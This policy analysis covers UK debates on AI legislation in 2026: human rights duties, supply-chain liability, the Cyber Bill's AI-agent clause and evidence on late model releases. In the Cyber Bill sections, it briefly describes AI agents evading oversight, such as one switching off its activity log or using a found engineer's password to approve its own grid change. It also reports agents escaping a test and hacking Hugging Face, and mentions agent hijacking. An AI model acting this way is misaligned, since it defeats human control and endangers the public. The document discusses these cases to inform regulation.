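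The third right depends on knowing that an organisation used AI at all. Data protection law gives people a right to information about decisions that software makes by itself. Lefley said they have no equivalent right when the software advises a human decision-maker. Someone who does find out may have to go to court. Judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully, is slow and expensive, and cannot be used against private companies. Lefley knew of one case on police use of facial recognition. Carlo worried that small charities were becoming the "regulators of last resort".

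Victims of private abuse also struggle to get a remedy. tèmítópé lasade-anderson runs Glitch, a charity that works against online abuse of black women. She told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about AI tools that turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual image. Sharing such an image is a crime, but she said the victim has no affordable way to get compensation. The government had rejected another committee's proposal for a quick and cheap civil process like the one in British Columbia.

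### What the bill would contain

The Human Rights Committee described how the law should work, but did not draft clauses. According to Rijo, a system that helps people shop or plan a party would face few requirements. A system that posed a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use it. Every organisation that designed, developed or deployed a high-risk system would have to carry out due diligence, meaning reasonable checks to find and prevent harm. The extent of these checks would depend on the organisation's role and the seriousness of the risk.

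Organisations would also have to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people, and explain in plain language what they use it for. Companies often object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Louise Hooper, a barrister who advises governments on AI, told the committee not to be "hoodwinked" by this argument. She wanted to know what data companies put into their systems, what they do with the systems, and whether they test the results for human rights breaches. Courts and the data protection regulator already know how to handle confidential material.

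The Joint Committee on Human Rights would ban subliminal techniques, the inference of people's emotions, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data, with a public consultation to settle the exact list. It would also ban the development of very powerful AI, such as superintelligence, that risked causing widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control. The committee's press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), omits the ban on developing such AI. The following day, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Andy Burnham to support a ban proposed by Alex Sobel, the committee's chair. The government said a ban was not the right approach. A law with this ban would be stricter with frontier developers than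 the Business Committee's proposal, which includes a power to stop dangerous models but no ban on a whole class of them.

A single independent regulator would oversee all this. It would write codes of practice, monitor harms, receive complaints from the public and punish organisations that broke the rules. It could also take a system off the market.

### An automated flag at a supermarket

The harms in the committee's summary include software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Suppose the supermarket with the CV scanner also buys software to detect theft at the tills. A software firm built it on an AI company's general-purpose model. The software flags a cashier because she gives far more refunds than her colleagues, but it doesn't take into account that she works on the returns desk. Her manager sees only a high risk score and dismisses her.

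Today she would have to seek a remedy mainly from the supermarket. If she has worked there long enough to qualify, she can claim unfair dismissal. A tribunal will ask whether the manager investigated properly, and she has a good case. If the software flags women or members of an ethnic minority more often, she may also have a discrimination claim, but the evidence is in records about other staff that she has never seen. Data protection law lets her contest a decision made without meaningful human involvement, but the supermarket will reply that a manager made this one. If she had received a written warning instead, she could not claim unfair dismissal, and the warning might stay on her file.

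The supermarket might then try to recover its losses from the software firm. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, considered such claims in a non-binding 2026 statement on how English law applies to harm caused by AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports the taskforce's view that whether a company can pass losses up the supply chain usually depends on the contract, including any promises about quality and any limits on liability. If the supermarket accepted terms that excluded liability for false flags, it would bear the loss. A large chain could perhaps negotiate better terms, but a care home or a corner shop buying the same software probably could not.

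The Human Rights Committee objects to this arrangement because it thinks developers have too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who often have less money and power and are badly placed to spot a fault or prevent the harm. Hooper called it inappropriate for deployers to carry risks created further up the chain, which they may not understand because nobody has explained them properly. She also said that US insurers were asking regulators to let them exclude widespread AI liabilities because they could not calculate the risk. A developer without insurance has more reason to pass the risk to its customers, and if the customer is a public body, taxpayers cover any losses.

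The cashier would find it hard to sue the software firm or the AI company. She has no contract with either, so she would probably have to prove negligence. According to the law firm Freshfields, the taskforce thinks liability is more likely to fall on careless users, or on developers of narrow applications, than on those of the underlying models. English courts are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, such as lost wages. Strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, would not help her either. Stevens & Bolton, another law firm, explains that it covers death, injury and property damage, and only when the AI is part of a physical product.

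The taskforce sees no serious gap in the law. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* sets out its view, and the law firm Burges Salmon describes one such tool. When several companies played a part in the damage, a court may ask whether each of them materially contributed to it, rather than whether the damage would have happened without that company. Judges could probably use this test to decide many AI cases sensibly. However, the committee's complaint is about who bears the loss. Commercial contracts will usually determine that, as the taskforce accepts, and the stronger party often writes them.

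The government has raised this concern too. In 2024 it reported early findings from its own review of liability, as described in Pinsent Masons' *AI adoption linked to risk understanding and regulation*. It found that gaps in the law made it difficult to hold AI developers to account and might be exposing business users to risks they did not fully understand. It thought this was also discouraging businesses from adopting AI.

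Under the committee's proposals, the software firm would have to carry out due diligence before selling the product. It might discover the problem with the returns desk by testing the software on staff with unusual duties. If Parliament classed the software as high-risk, the firm would also need approval. The AI company would have duties suited to its own role, which might include telling the software firm what its model does unreliably. The supermarket would have to tell cashiers about the software. The manager would have to do more than sign off the software's conclusion, because the committee does not accept that merely having a "human in the loop" is meaningful involvement.

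The cashier could complain to the new regulator, which could investigate all three companies and punish the one at fault. But a fine would not repay her lost wages. To recover them, she would need the bill to let her claim directly against whichever company had failed in its duty. To protect the supermarket, the bill would also have to limit the use of contracts to shift the cost onto it. The drafters' choices on these two points would matter to the cashier and the supermarket at least as much as the size of the fines.

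Lefley compared this division of responsibility to knife law, which bans making some types of knife, restricts who can buy others, and punishes people who carry them without good reason. Knife law shows that Parliament can place duties on makers, sellers and users at the same time. AI is harder because the fault is less visible. The false flag might come from the model, the software firm's settings or the supermarket's staff records. Lord Murray, a Conservative peer on the committee, expected very complex arguments about causation. Piernot describes a similar difficulty in EU law in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*. The organisation that has to explain a decision often does not hold the evidence. A duty on the supermarket to explain the flag would therefore achieve little unless its suppliers had to keep records and hand them over.

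### How this differs from a frontier safety law

A frontier safety law is mainly meant to protect the public from rare but very large harms, such as a biological attack. Under such a law, the regulator might deal only with AI companies. The committee's bill would also protect individuals from harms that may be small nationally but serious for them, such as losing a job or a benefit. Individuals would therefore need their own rights under the bill, including the right to know that AI was used and to challenge the result.

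The two laws would also cover different systems. ControlAI's training licence depends on how much computation a developer uses, so it would cover a very large model even if people used it only for low-risk tasks. The Human Rights Committee would base duties on how a system is used, so a small program that decides who gets a benefit could face heavier duties than a chatbot that runs on a far larger model.

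A broader law would change when a duty begins. Under a frontier law, a developer would have to act when it trained a powerful model, prepared to release it or discovered a serious incident. Under the broader law, a duty could also begin when a police force started using a system that had been on sale for years, or when an employer started using an existing tool to discipline staff. These uses would create new risks to people even though nobody had built a new model.

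Even so, the two overlap, because both committees want public control over the release of dangerous systems. Parliament could put both sets of rules in one act. The broader law would still need far more regulatory staff, because it would apply to thousands of organisations as well as a handful of developers.

### Support for the bill, and the missing reply

Several organisations that gave evidence want a general law, though they disagree about its form. In *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) asks for a flexible framework that covers all AI systems in the public and private sectors. It opposes blanket exemptions for particular sectors and wants an independent agency to assess risks continuously and involve the people affected. In *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, Privacy International argues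 that AI should have to comply with human rights like any other technology. It also warns that AI is becoming infrastructure on which public services will depend, which would make a harmful system harder to remove.

JUSTICE was more cautious about a single regulator. Lefley, like the government, saw merit in relying on sector regulators. She called Lord Holmes's proposed AI Authority, which would look for gaps between those regulators, "a good middle ground". The Law Society favoured rules based on principles and risk if the government legislated, but Wong did not tell the committee that a new act was essential. The Law Society's evidence supports the committee's method more clearly than the committee's demand for a bill.

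The government had until 14 November 2026, two months, to reply to the report. It missed the deadline, leaving the committee without an official answer on liability or on most of its proposed bans. The deadline is a parliamentary convention, so there is no penalty for missing it. JUSTICE, Privacy International and eight other signatories complained to Burnham in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December. They asked for a bill with duties across the life of an AI system, bans, an independent regulator, ratification of the Convention, and no exemptions that would weaken rights protections.

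### Cost, overlap and the pace of change

Wong warned that too much regulation could discourage innovation and leave Britain using AI made in other countries. The committee answers that low-risk systems would have few obligations and that the law should not place unjustified burdens on business. How much this helps depends on how many systems count as high-risk. Prior approval could be especially expensive, because suppliers update software often and a regulator would have to decide which updates needed fresh approval. As with the duty to prevent harm, small firms would find this hardest to bear.

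The committee also quotes Lefley as saying that "the only growth worth having is one that protects human rights." Reasonable people share this priority, but the remark does not show what the bill would cost or how many harms it would prevent.

Another objection is that employment, equality and data protection laws already prohibit much of what worries the committee, and the government could spend more on enforcing them. Lasade-Anderson replied that Parliament did not design these laws for AI, and that they rely on individuals, charities and under-resourced regulators to act after the harm has happened. The committee adds that they mainly bind deployers. This is a good argument for duties on developers, whom the existing laws often miss, but a weaker one for new duties on deployers such as the supermarket, because Parliament could strengthen the laws that already bind them.

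The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, has drafted a narrower bill on employers' use of AI, with advice from a committee that included unions, universities, the trade body techUK and MPs from several parties. Such a law could protect the cashier without setting up a regulator for the whole economy. It would not help someone wrongly flagged by a benefits algorithm, and Parliament would need to pass further laws for policing, welfare and health.

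A new regulator's decisions could also conflict with those of existing regulators. The data protection regulator might find that the till software handled personal data lawfully, while the AI regulator ordered its withdrawal. A single point of contact would make it easier for the cashier to complain, but the bill would still have to specify which regulator had the final say. Some existing rules might also need to change. For instance, the software firm needs information about ethnicity to test the software for racial bias, but data protection law restricts its use.

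Hooper worried instead about the risk-based approach that the committee later recommended. She called it "regulating backwards", because Parliament lists the uses it knows to be dangerous and then waits for the next ones to cause harm. She thought a law that began with people's rights might work better. Like most supporters of a frontier law, the committee would put the details in codes of practice rather than in the act, which partly addresses Hooper's concern. Lefley pointed out that police interviews in England and Wales already work this way, under codes that supplement the Police and Criminal Evidence Act. But she recognised that relying on codes could create a democratic deficit. For policing, JUSTICE has proposed a permanent citizens' panel or assembly to help decide how forces adopt AI.

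## The government's case for targeted powers instead of a general law

The government has not replied to the Human Rights Committee, so its case against a general law comes mainly from ministers' speeches, interviews and statements to Parliament. Ministers accept that advanced AI carries serious risks. They want regulators who know their own sectors to deal with most of these risks, and they think AISI learns more about new models through trust than it would by compulsion. They prefer narrow laws on specific risks where existing law falls short. They argue that rules on the frontier models themselves need international agreement.

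### Sector knowledge, trust and narrow laws

In February 2026 a peer asked how well the law dealt with cyber threats linked to AI. Baroness Lloyd answered that data protection, competition, equality and online safety rules already apply to AI systems, as Parallel Parliament records. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, likewise said in December that Britain relies on sector-based oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). This approach works best where a sector has an experienced regulator. The energy regulator knows what happens when a substation fails, while a new AI regulator would have to learn it. The argument is much weaker for recruitment or benefits, where Birtwistle found no competent regulator.

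The argument about trust concerns AISI, which needs diplomacy to keep its access to unreleased models. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to MPs on 12 October, Narayan (2026) described several weeks of work with the companies and the US government, including a gathering of developers hosted by the King in Scotland and talks at the United Nations in New York. He confirmed that AISI was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Guardian report that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created.

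Supporters of a frontier law can draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. If ministers had to work for weeks to keep AISI's access, a developer in California or the US government could later change its mind and end it, which is a reason to give AISI a legal right to it. But an act of Parliament would not bind the US government, so ministers would still need diplomacy.

When Parliament writes a narrow law, it knows what it is trying to prevent. A rule about reporting cyberattacks on hospitals can specify who reports, to whom and how fast, whereas a duty on all frontier developers has to cover dangers that nobody has yet described. The drawback is that Parliament may learn of a risk only after it has caused harm, which is close to Hooper's complaint about regulating backwards.

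Narrow laws can also be slow. The Cyber Bill, the government's main example of this approach, had been in development for more than five years by November 2026, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). Ministers were able to add a clause on AI within weeks only because the bill was already going through Parliament when they wanted one.

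### How the position moved between September and December 2026

In September the government sounded open to a frontier law. Narayan told MPs on 7 September that frontier AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision, were becoming more autonomous. The following week, just after the Human Rights Committee published its report, a government spokesperson warned against assuming that current rules would "always be sufficient" as AI improved. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) took this to mean that further rules for frontier developers were possible. The spokesperson said any new measures would be based on evidence and focused on identified risks, but did not announce a bill.

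OpenAI, one of the companies Labour had promised to regulate, had by then backed binding UK requirements for the few organisations that develop the most capable models. This went further than what the Labour government was offering. OpenAI's support makes it harder to assume that every developer would respond to a British law by withdrawing. However, a company may support regulation partly to shape it, so OpenAI might not accept whatever Parliament passed.

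On 12 October Narayan gave a speech at Imperial College London and sent MPs the written statement. He told them that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own technology. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He also gave the companies non-binding advice: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

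Most of what Narayan announced needed no legislation. He extended a programme in which government security staff had used frontier AI, in two pilot schemes, to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments. Officials would plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, because such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. The government would explore whether British expertise in computer hardware could help to verify companies' claims about their AI. The only legislative proposal was to consider strengthening the Cyber Bill. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, asked whether the pledges went far enough. Four days before the speech, Breese had described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

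Reynolds was much more definite on the BBC on 6 December. According to Constantin, he said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, and that no single country could pass a law to regulate frontier AI on its own. He worried that Britain might take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports his view that getting rid of the risks is "not as easy" as passing a law.

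Most supporters of a frontier law argue that it would reduce the risks, or at least help the government learn about them sooner, not that it would eliminate them. Reynolds's stronger point is the possible loss of access, which depends on how companies would behave.

Reynolds's remarks do not strictly contradict the earlier ones. A promise to legislate "wherever necessary" lets ministers decide what is necessary, and Reynolds, the business secretary, had decided that compulsory testing was not. But in September the government had left open further rules for frontier developers, and by December he had rejected the best-known one. Five days before the interview, Andy Burnham had included independent verification among his four principles for AI. That principle is compatible with Reynolds's position only if companies agree to let someone verify their claims.

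### The AI clause in the Cyber Bill

The government introduced the Cyber Bill in November 2025 to update the security rules for computer systems behind essential services. On 19 October 2026, a week after Narayan's speech, it tabled a new clause on AI agents. The House of Lords agreed to the clause on 26 October.

The clause applies to a "regulated person", which in law can be an individual, a company or a public body, but in practice means an organisation that the bill regulates. These organisations include operators of essential services such as energy, health care and drinking water. They also include data centres, providers of certain digital services such as cloud computing, and managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT systems. Regulators could add "critical suppliers", which a UK government factsheet describes as the most important suppliers to essential and digital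 services.

Many organisations discussed so far fall outside this list. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) does not cover the food sector, so the clause would not apply to the supermarket's CV scanner or its till software. Martin reports that many observers have criticised the government for leaving most of the public sector out of the bill. The excluded bodies probably include the Department for Work and Pensions, the target of the cyberattack that prompted Burnham's four principles.

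The clause concerns a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. The Cabinet Office had earlier described loss of control as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. On an ordinary reading, an organisation loses oversight when its staff can no longer see or check what the agent is doing, and loses control when they can no longer stop or redirect it. Either can happen without the other. An agent that switches off its activity log may still stop when instructed, and staff may be able to see every step an agent takes but be unable to stop or redirect it.

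If a manager reads and approves an agent's bad recommendation, the result may be an expensive mistake, but nobody has lost control of the agent. The case is harder when a criminal takes over an agent by feeding it false instructions, because the organisation has lost control of the agent but a human is still directing it. Regulations would need to settle whether this counts as loss of control, because defences against a hijacker may differ from defences against an agent that exceeds its instructions unprompted.

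Parliament would leave most of the detail to these later regulations. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow the amendment. Ministers would have to decide which organisations have duties, how serious an incident must be before reporting becomes mandatory, and what precautions to require. They have said they want organisations to identify and report near misses so that others can learn from them.

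The regulations could also let regulators inspect organisations, require tests of their AI systems and penalise organisations that do not comply. The Cyber Bill already penalises breaches of its main duties. As introduced, it allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches. The clause therefore makes compulsory testing possible, although Reynolds rejected it for frontier models before release. The two kinds of test differ mainly in when they happen and who has to arrange them. A water company might have to test an AI agent before connecting it to the pumps, even though the developer had released the underlying model months earlier without a compulsory test.

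The clause is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Both Houses must agree on the same text before the bill can receive royal assent.

In October, peers had defeated the government on two other amendments. One called for a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cyber security, and the other for regular reviews of whether the legislation was fit for purpose. The reviews would be particularly useful for the AI clause, because the AI agents that organisations use will probably change faster than the regulations.

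### When an electricity company's agent escapes its control

Suppose a company runs the network that carries electricity to homes in one region. It buys an AI agent from a software firm, which built it on an American developer's model. The agent reads sensor data and plans repairs, but an engineer has to approve any change to the flow of power. The agent finds an engineer's password in an old maintenance file and tries to use it to approve its own plan.

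If the password works and the change cuts off several thousand homes, the bill's ordinary rules would probably be enough. The company would have to notify its regulator within 24 hours of learning of the incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, would receive both.

An engineer might instead notice the change and reverse it before anyone lost power. The company might still have to report this, because the bill extends reporting to significant incidents that affect a system's security without interrupting service. But officials and companies could disagree about whether one misused password was significant.

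The AI clause would add the most if the password had expired and the agent's attempt had failed. Nobody would have lost power and the system would have stayed secure, so the company might see nothing to report. But other companies using the same agent would want to know, because their old passwords might still work. Regulations under the clause could require the company to report this near miss. A regulator could then order a test in which the agent works on a copy of the network with a valid password within its reach.

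The electricity company can give investigators its own records and the agent's activity logs, but it cannot tell them how the American developer trained the model or whether the model has behaved this way for other customers. The government has promised further regulations on how essential services manage risks from their suppliers, which may include contractual requirements and security checks. The company could therefore contractually require the software firm to help after an incident, and the software firm could seek the same promise from the developer. A large developer might refuse to change its standard terms for one British customer.

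A regulator could go further and designate the software firm or the developer as a critical supplier. This would be easier to justify if dozens of energy companies relied on the same model, since one fault could then affect them all. If only this company used it, the regulator might instead tell the company to disconnect the agent.

If the model were open-weight, the regulator could ask even less of the developer. The electricity company might have downloaded and adapted it without the developer knowing. The developer could explain how it had trained the model but could not correct the company's copy. Only the electricity company could switch the agent off, so rules aimed at it would do the most good.

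### Two readings of the clause

Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, published on the website UnHerd, that the clause would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with broad discretion to inspect them and require tests of their models. The government's factsheet, *Agentic AI resilience measures*, describes a narrower measure. It says the clause is not a general framework for AI and does not automatically cover companies that build models.

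Smith is right that being based abroad would not exempt a company from the bill. The law firm Travers Smith explains in *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* that the bill covers newly regulated organisations that provide relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established. An American firm that runs data centres in Britain, for example, would not be exempt because its headquarters are in the US.

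But Smith's example is narrower than her claim about companies anywhere. She writes that if an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier. A regulator would first need to find an important connection between the developer and an essential or digital service in the UK. If no such service used a Chinese company's model, the company would have no duties under the clause, even if thousands of people in Britain used its chatbot at home.

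Some developers may come under the bill because of other services they provide. Google makes the Gemini models and also sells cloud computing, which the existing cyber rules cover. If Google used an AI agent to run its cloud service for British customers, regulations under the clause might apply to that agent. That alone would not make them apply to everything Google does with Gemini.

The government's reading is therefore closer to how the bill works, but the clause's reach will depend on the regulations. Ministers could write a short reporting rule for electricity and water companies. They could also let regulators designate several frontier developers as critical suppliers and order tests of their models. At least for models used in essential services, that would come close to the narrow frontier law that Reynolds rejected. The factsheet describes the current government's intentions, and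 a later government could use the power differently.

Smith's complaint about scrutiny is therefore stronger than her reading of the clause. The government tabled the clause at the last stage at which peers could make substantial changes, and peers had one week to examine it. She expected Monday's debate to be the only real chance for scrutiny. MPs considered the Lords' amendments a month later, but neither House could examine regulations that ministers had not written. When ministers present them, Parliament will normally be unable to amend them.

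She also warns that the clause could make it harder for Britain to get the newest American and Chinese models, which it needs to find and fix weaknesses in its own software. Her example is a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, that OpenAI's tools helped uncover in October. Ministers make much the same argument against a frontier law. If legal duties do put access at risk, ministers have a reason to keep the regulations under their own clause modest.

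Even the broadest version would leave out much of what the Business Committee wants. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face in July, no British essential service was involved. Regulations under the clause could help Britain after escaped agents reached a hospital or power network, but they would not require a developer to contain its agents during a test in the United States.

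### International agreement first

Reynolds's first reason for waiting is that companies build frontier models mainly in the United States and China. He told the BBC that much of the race between developers is about competition between those two powers. Constantin reports that Reynolds thought proposing rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

Reynolds is right that a British law could not stop an American or Chinese company from training a dangerous model in its own country. The ban on superintelligence that the Human Rights Committee wants would need the agreement of the US and China, because a ban in Britain alone would leave nearly all the relevant companies free to continue.

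The argument is weaker when applied to what companies sell in Britain. Liam Byrne, the chair of the Business Committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold here. Britain already sets safety standards for cars from Germany and Japan without controlling the factories, and a manufacturer that dislikes the standards can choose not to sell here. Reynolds fears that AI developers would do the same. British buyers might then have no equally capable model to use instead, whereas they can usually find another car if a manufacturer withdraws.

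The government does not always wait for international agreement before it legislates. The Cyber Bill, a national law, covers some foreign companies, and ministers added AI agents to it without first negotiating a treaty. To be consistent, they must believe that national law is suitable for protecting British services but not for controlling the models behind them. That distinction is reasonable, but a reporting duty on developers could fall on either side of it. For example, a report that a model had escaped its safeguards would come from the company that trained the model, but it would help to protect British hospitals.

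The Business Committee agrees that the world needs a global convention on AI, but argues that national law and the convention should advance together instead of one after the other. It sees an opportunity in 2027, when the UK holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China.

National laws have sometimes come before a treaty and helped to shape it. The United States and Sweden banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs in the late 1970s, about a decade before countries agreed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. By then, governments had seen that companies could make sprays without CFCs. A British law on incident reporting might similarly show other countries what developers can report without giving away trade secrets. But Britain's example would have less influence. The United States was a leading producer of CFCs and a large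 market for them, while Britain is a much smaller market for AI and has no leading developer of its own.

The G20 presidency would also give Britain limited power. Britain would host the meetings and shape the agenda, but members act by consensus and their declarations are not legally binding. The United States or China could block anything it thought would slow its own companies. A full treaty within the year is very unlikely. A shared definition of a serious AI incident, or an agreement to warn other governments quickly about one, would be more realistic.

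Even sharing warnings may be difficult. According to Telecompaper, the government's October changes to the Cyber Bill would limit international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. British regulators could discuss an incident with American and most European counterparts but not with China, whose agreement ministers would need for any global rules on frontier AI. The restriction has obvious security reasons, but a warning system that included China would need a separate arrangement.

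If the government keeps seeking international agreement before it legislates, Britain could spend its G20 year asking other countries to accept duties that it has not placed on any developer itself. Ministers could reply that a British law would have annoyed the Americans and achieved little. Under the committee's approach, Parliament might pass rules that a later convention contradicts, and then have to change them. That would be inconvenient, but Parliament often amends laws to fit new treaties. Waiting has no obvious end, because ministers have set no date after which they would legislate without an agreement.

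## Would a UK law delay or block access to new models?

Jonathan Reynolds might have meant several things when he warned that Britain could lose access to frontier models. A company could refuse to sell a model to British customers, or start selling it to them some weeks after the American launch. It could also launch in Britain on the same day as everywhere else but stop letting AISI test the model beforehand. People often treat these outcomes as the same, although each would hurt different people and need different evidence to establish.

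Reynolds seems to have had the first possibility in mind when he argued against compulsory testing before release. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) explains that British organisations mostly get advanced AI from overseas companies, through software subscriptions and cloud services, so a rule those companies must meet before release could affect many industries at once. If the company that supplies the model for the supermarket's CV scanner decided not to meet the rule, the software firm would have to rebuild the scanner on another model or stay with an old one.

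Smith wrote in UnHerd in October that regulatory friction was already delaying British access to new models. According to Constantin, the Guardian reported on 6 December that officials were worried AISI might lose its early access. British customers might not notice that loss, at least until something went wrong.

The effect on access also depends heavily on the kind of law. A duty to report incidents gives a company little reason to hold back a launch. A rule that AISI must finish its tests before launch could easily cause delay, and a power to stop a dangerous model is meant to keep that model off the market.

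### How often models have reached Britain late

The best evidence on delay is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared releases in the EU and the UK with those in the United States. When a model came late or not at all, they used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

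The study found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Smith reports both figures correctly. They combine late models with models that never arrived, and the study's published summary gives no minimum length for a delay. The percentages therefore do not show how long British customers usually waited.

Of every 100 models released in the United States, about 93 reached Britain on time and 89 reached the EU on time. That difference amounts to about 15 models over the eight years.

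The study does not show that the AI Act accounts for those four models. Britain had seven late or missing releases in every 100 without any law on frontier models, so something else was causing delays. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025, so they applied during only ten months of the data, and nobody could enforce them until August 2026. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any releases.

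The main cause was data protection law, as *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) also reported. The GDPR is the EU's data protection regulation, and the UK kept a very similar law after leaving. The researchers counted 68 delays and non-releases. They attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to something else, such as a shortage of computing power or weak support for local languages. The 68 seem to count the two markets separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 come to about 41 and 26. GovAI calls its judgements on regulation tentative. A company may also prefer blaming a regulator to admitting that its product was not ready.

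Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, but the EU did worse. GovAI says this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. Meta's experience fits this explanation. In June 2024 it paused plans to train its models on public posts by European and British users, after regulators raised concerns. It revived the plans in Britain that September, but in the EU only the following spring.

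Delays became rarer over the eight years, possibly because regulators had clarified the rules and companies had built up their legal departments. A new frontier law would bring back some uncertainty about the rules, especially if it included the Business Committee's general duty to prevent harm.

Reynolds was talking about frontier models, and Britain's record on those is better than the 7% suggests. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it ranked first, although European programmers could build on the model from the first day. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model came late to either market, which weakens Smith's claim that regulation "is already delaying" access, at least for those months.

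The study covers four American companies, so it does not show how Chinese developers would react to a British law. It also shows little about models that a company offers only to selected customers, such as Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber. A British bank that is not selected has no access to the model, even if the statistics show no delay to any public release.

The study's main limitation is that neither market had an enforceable frontier law during the period, so it cannot show what one would do. Newer data could, because the EU has been able to enforce its rules since August 2026 while Britain still has none, and the two have similar data protection laws. If researchers extended the study by a year or two and the gap between the markets grew, the AI Act would become a likely cause. American restrictions would distort this comparison less than most other factors, provided they affected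 both markets equally. The researchers would also need to record each delay in days, because ministers might accept a week's wait for a safety test but not six months.

How long a UK test would delay a launch would depend heavily on AISI's capacity. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, has called for testing before release, comparing it to the safety checks on aircraft and drugs. According to Business Quarter, she put AISI's funding at £80 million a year, against more than £2 trillion of annual spending on AI worldwide. AISI would also sometimes have to clear several models at once. On 22 September 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

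Parliament could limit the wait by letting a company go ahead if AISI had not objected within, say, 30 days. The company could avoid the wait altogether by giving AISI the model while its own staff were still running their final checks. With a deadline, however, AISI might run out of time on the model that most needed attention.

### Late products and the laws companies blamed

Companies have blamed late European launches on several laws, most of which are not about AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) described three cases. Apple cited the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest technology platforms open up to competitors. OpenAI's case involved the AI Act, and Meta's involved the GDPR. According to Euronews (2026), companies cite these three laws most often.

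TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* gives more examples. Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe. Its chatbot in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram reached the EU 18 months after the United States. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, came nine months late and at first to only eight EU countries. Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for phones and computers, was late too.

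Several of these are consumer products built on a model, so they would mostly be absent from GovAI's count of model releases. A chatbot inside a messaging app handles private conversations, and a phone feature may shut out a competitor's version. Privacy and competition laws therefore apply to them regardless of how safe the underlying model is. A British law on dangerous capabilities would address different risks, so the 18-month wait for Meta's chatbot is poor evidence of how such a law would affect access to new models.

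British launch dates help to test the companies' explanations. Apple Intelligence came to British iPhones in December 2024, several months before it reached most of the EU. That fits Apple's explanation that the Digital Markets Act delayed the EU launch, because the Act does not apply in Britain. The AI Act does not apply in Britain either, yet OpenAI left out both Britain and the EU when it launched a new voice mode for ChatGPT in September 2024. Either the AI Act was not the reason, or OpenAI found it simpler to treat the two as one market. In the second case, EU rules could delay British launches even if the UK passed no law of its own.

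A delayed launch may leave customers better off if the company uses the extra months to fix a real fault. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, and noyb, a privacy campaign group, told TechRepublic that developers have to make products that protect people's safety and privacy.

But sometimes the delayed product is one that would protect people. Taylor Wessing quotes a Meta executive who complained that European regulation could slow the launch of "safety and integrity tools". Reynolds, like Smith, worries that Britain could lose models it needs for its own defence. This is the most persuasive argument against delay, because holding a model back from British hospitals and banks would not stop a criminal abroad from using it against them. Parliament could reduce the problem by giving organisations that defend important networks early, supervised access to a model while AISI was still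 testing it.

### Would companies leave the British market?

As Liam Byrne replied to Reynolds, Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. But a company can refuse those terms, and its decision would depend on how much it earns in Britain and how much the law would cost it.

Britain is not in a strong bargaining position because it depends on American and Chinese models. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, similarly describes Europe as a consumer of AI with very little influence over how it develops. Britain has about 69 million people, compared with about 450 million in the EU, so a company would have far fewer customers over which to spread the cost of a purely British requirement.

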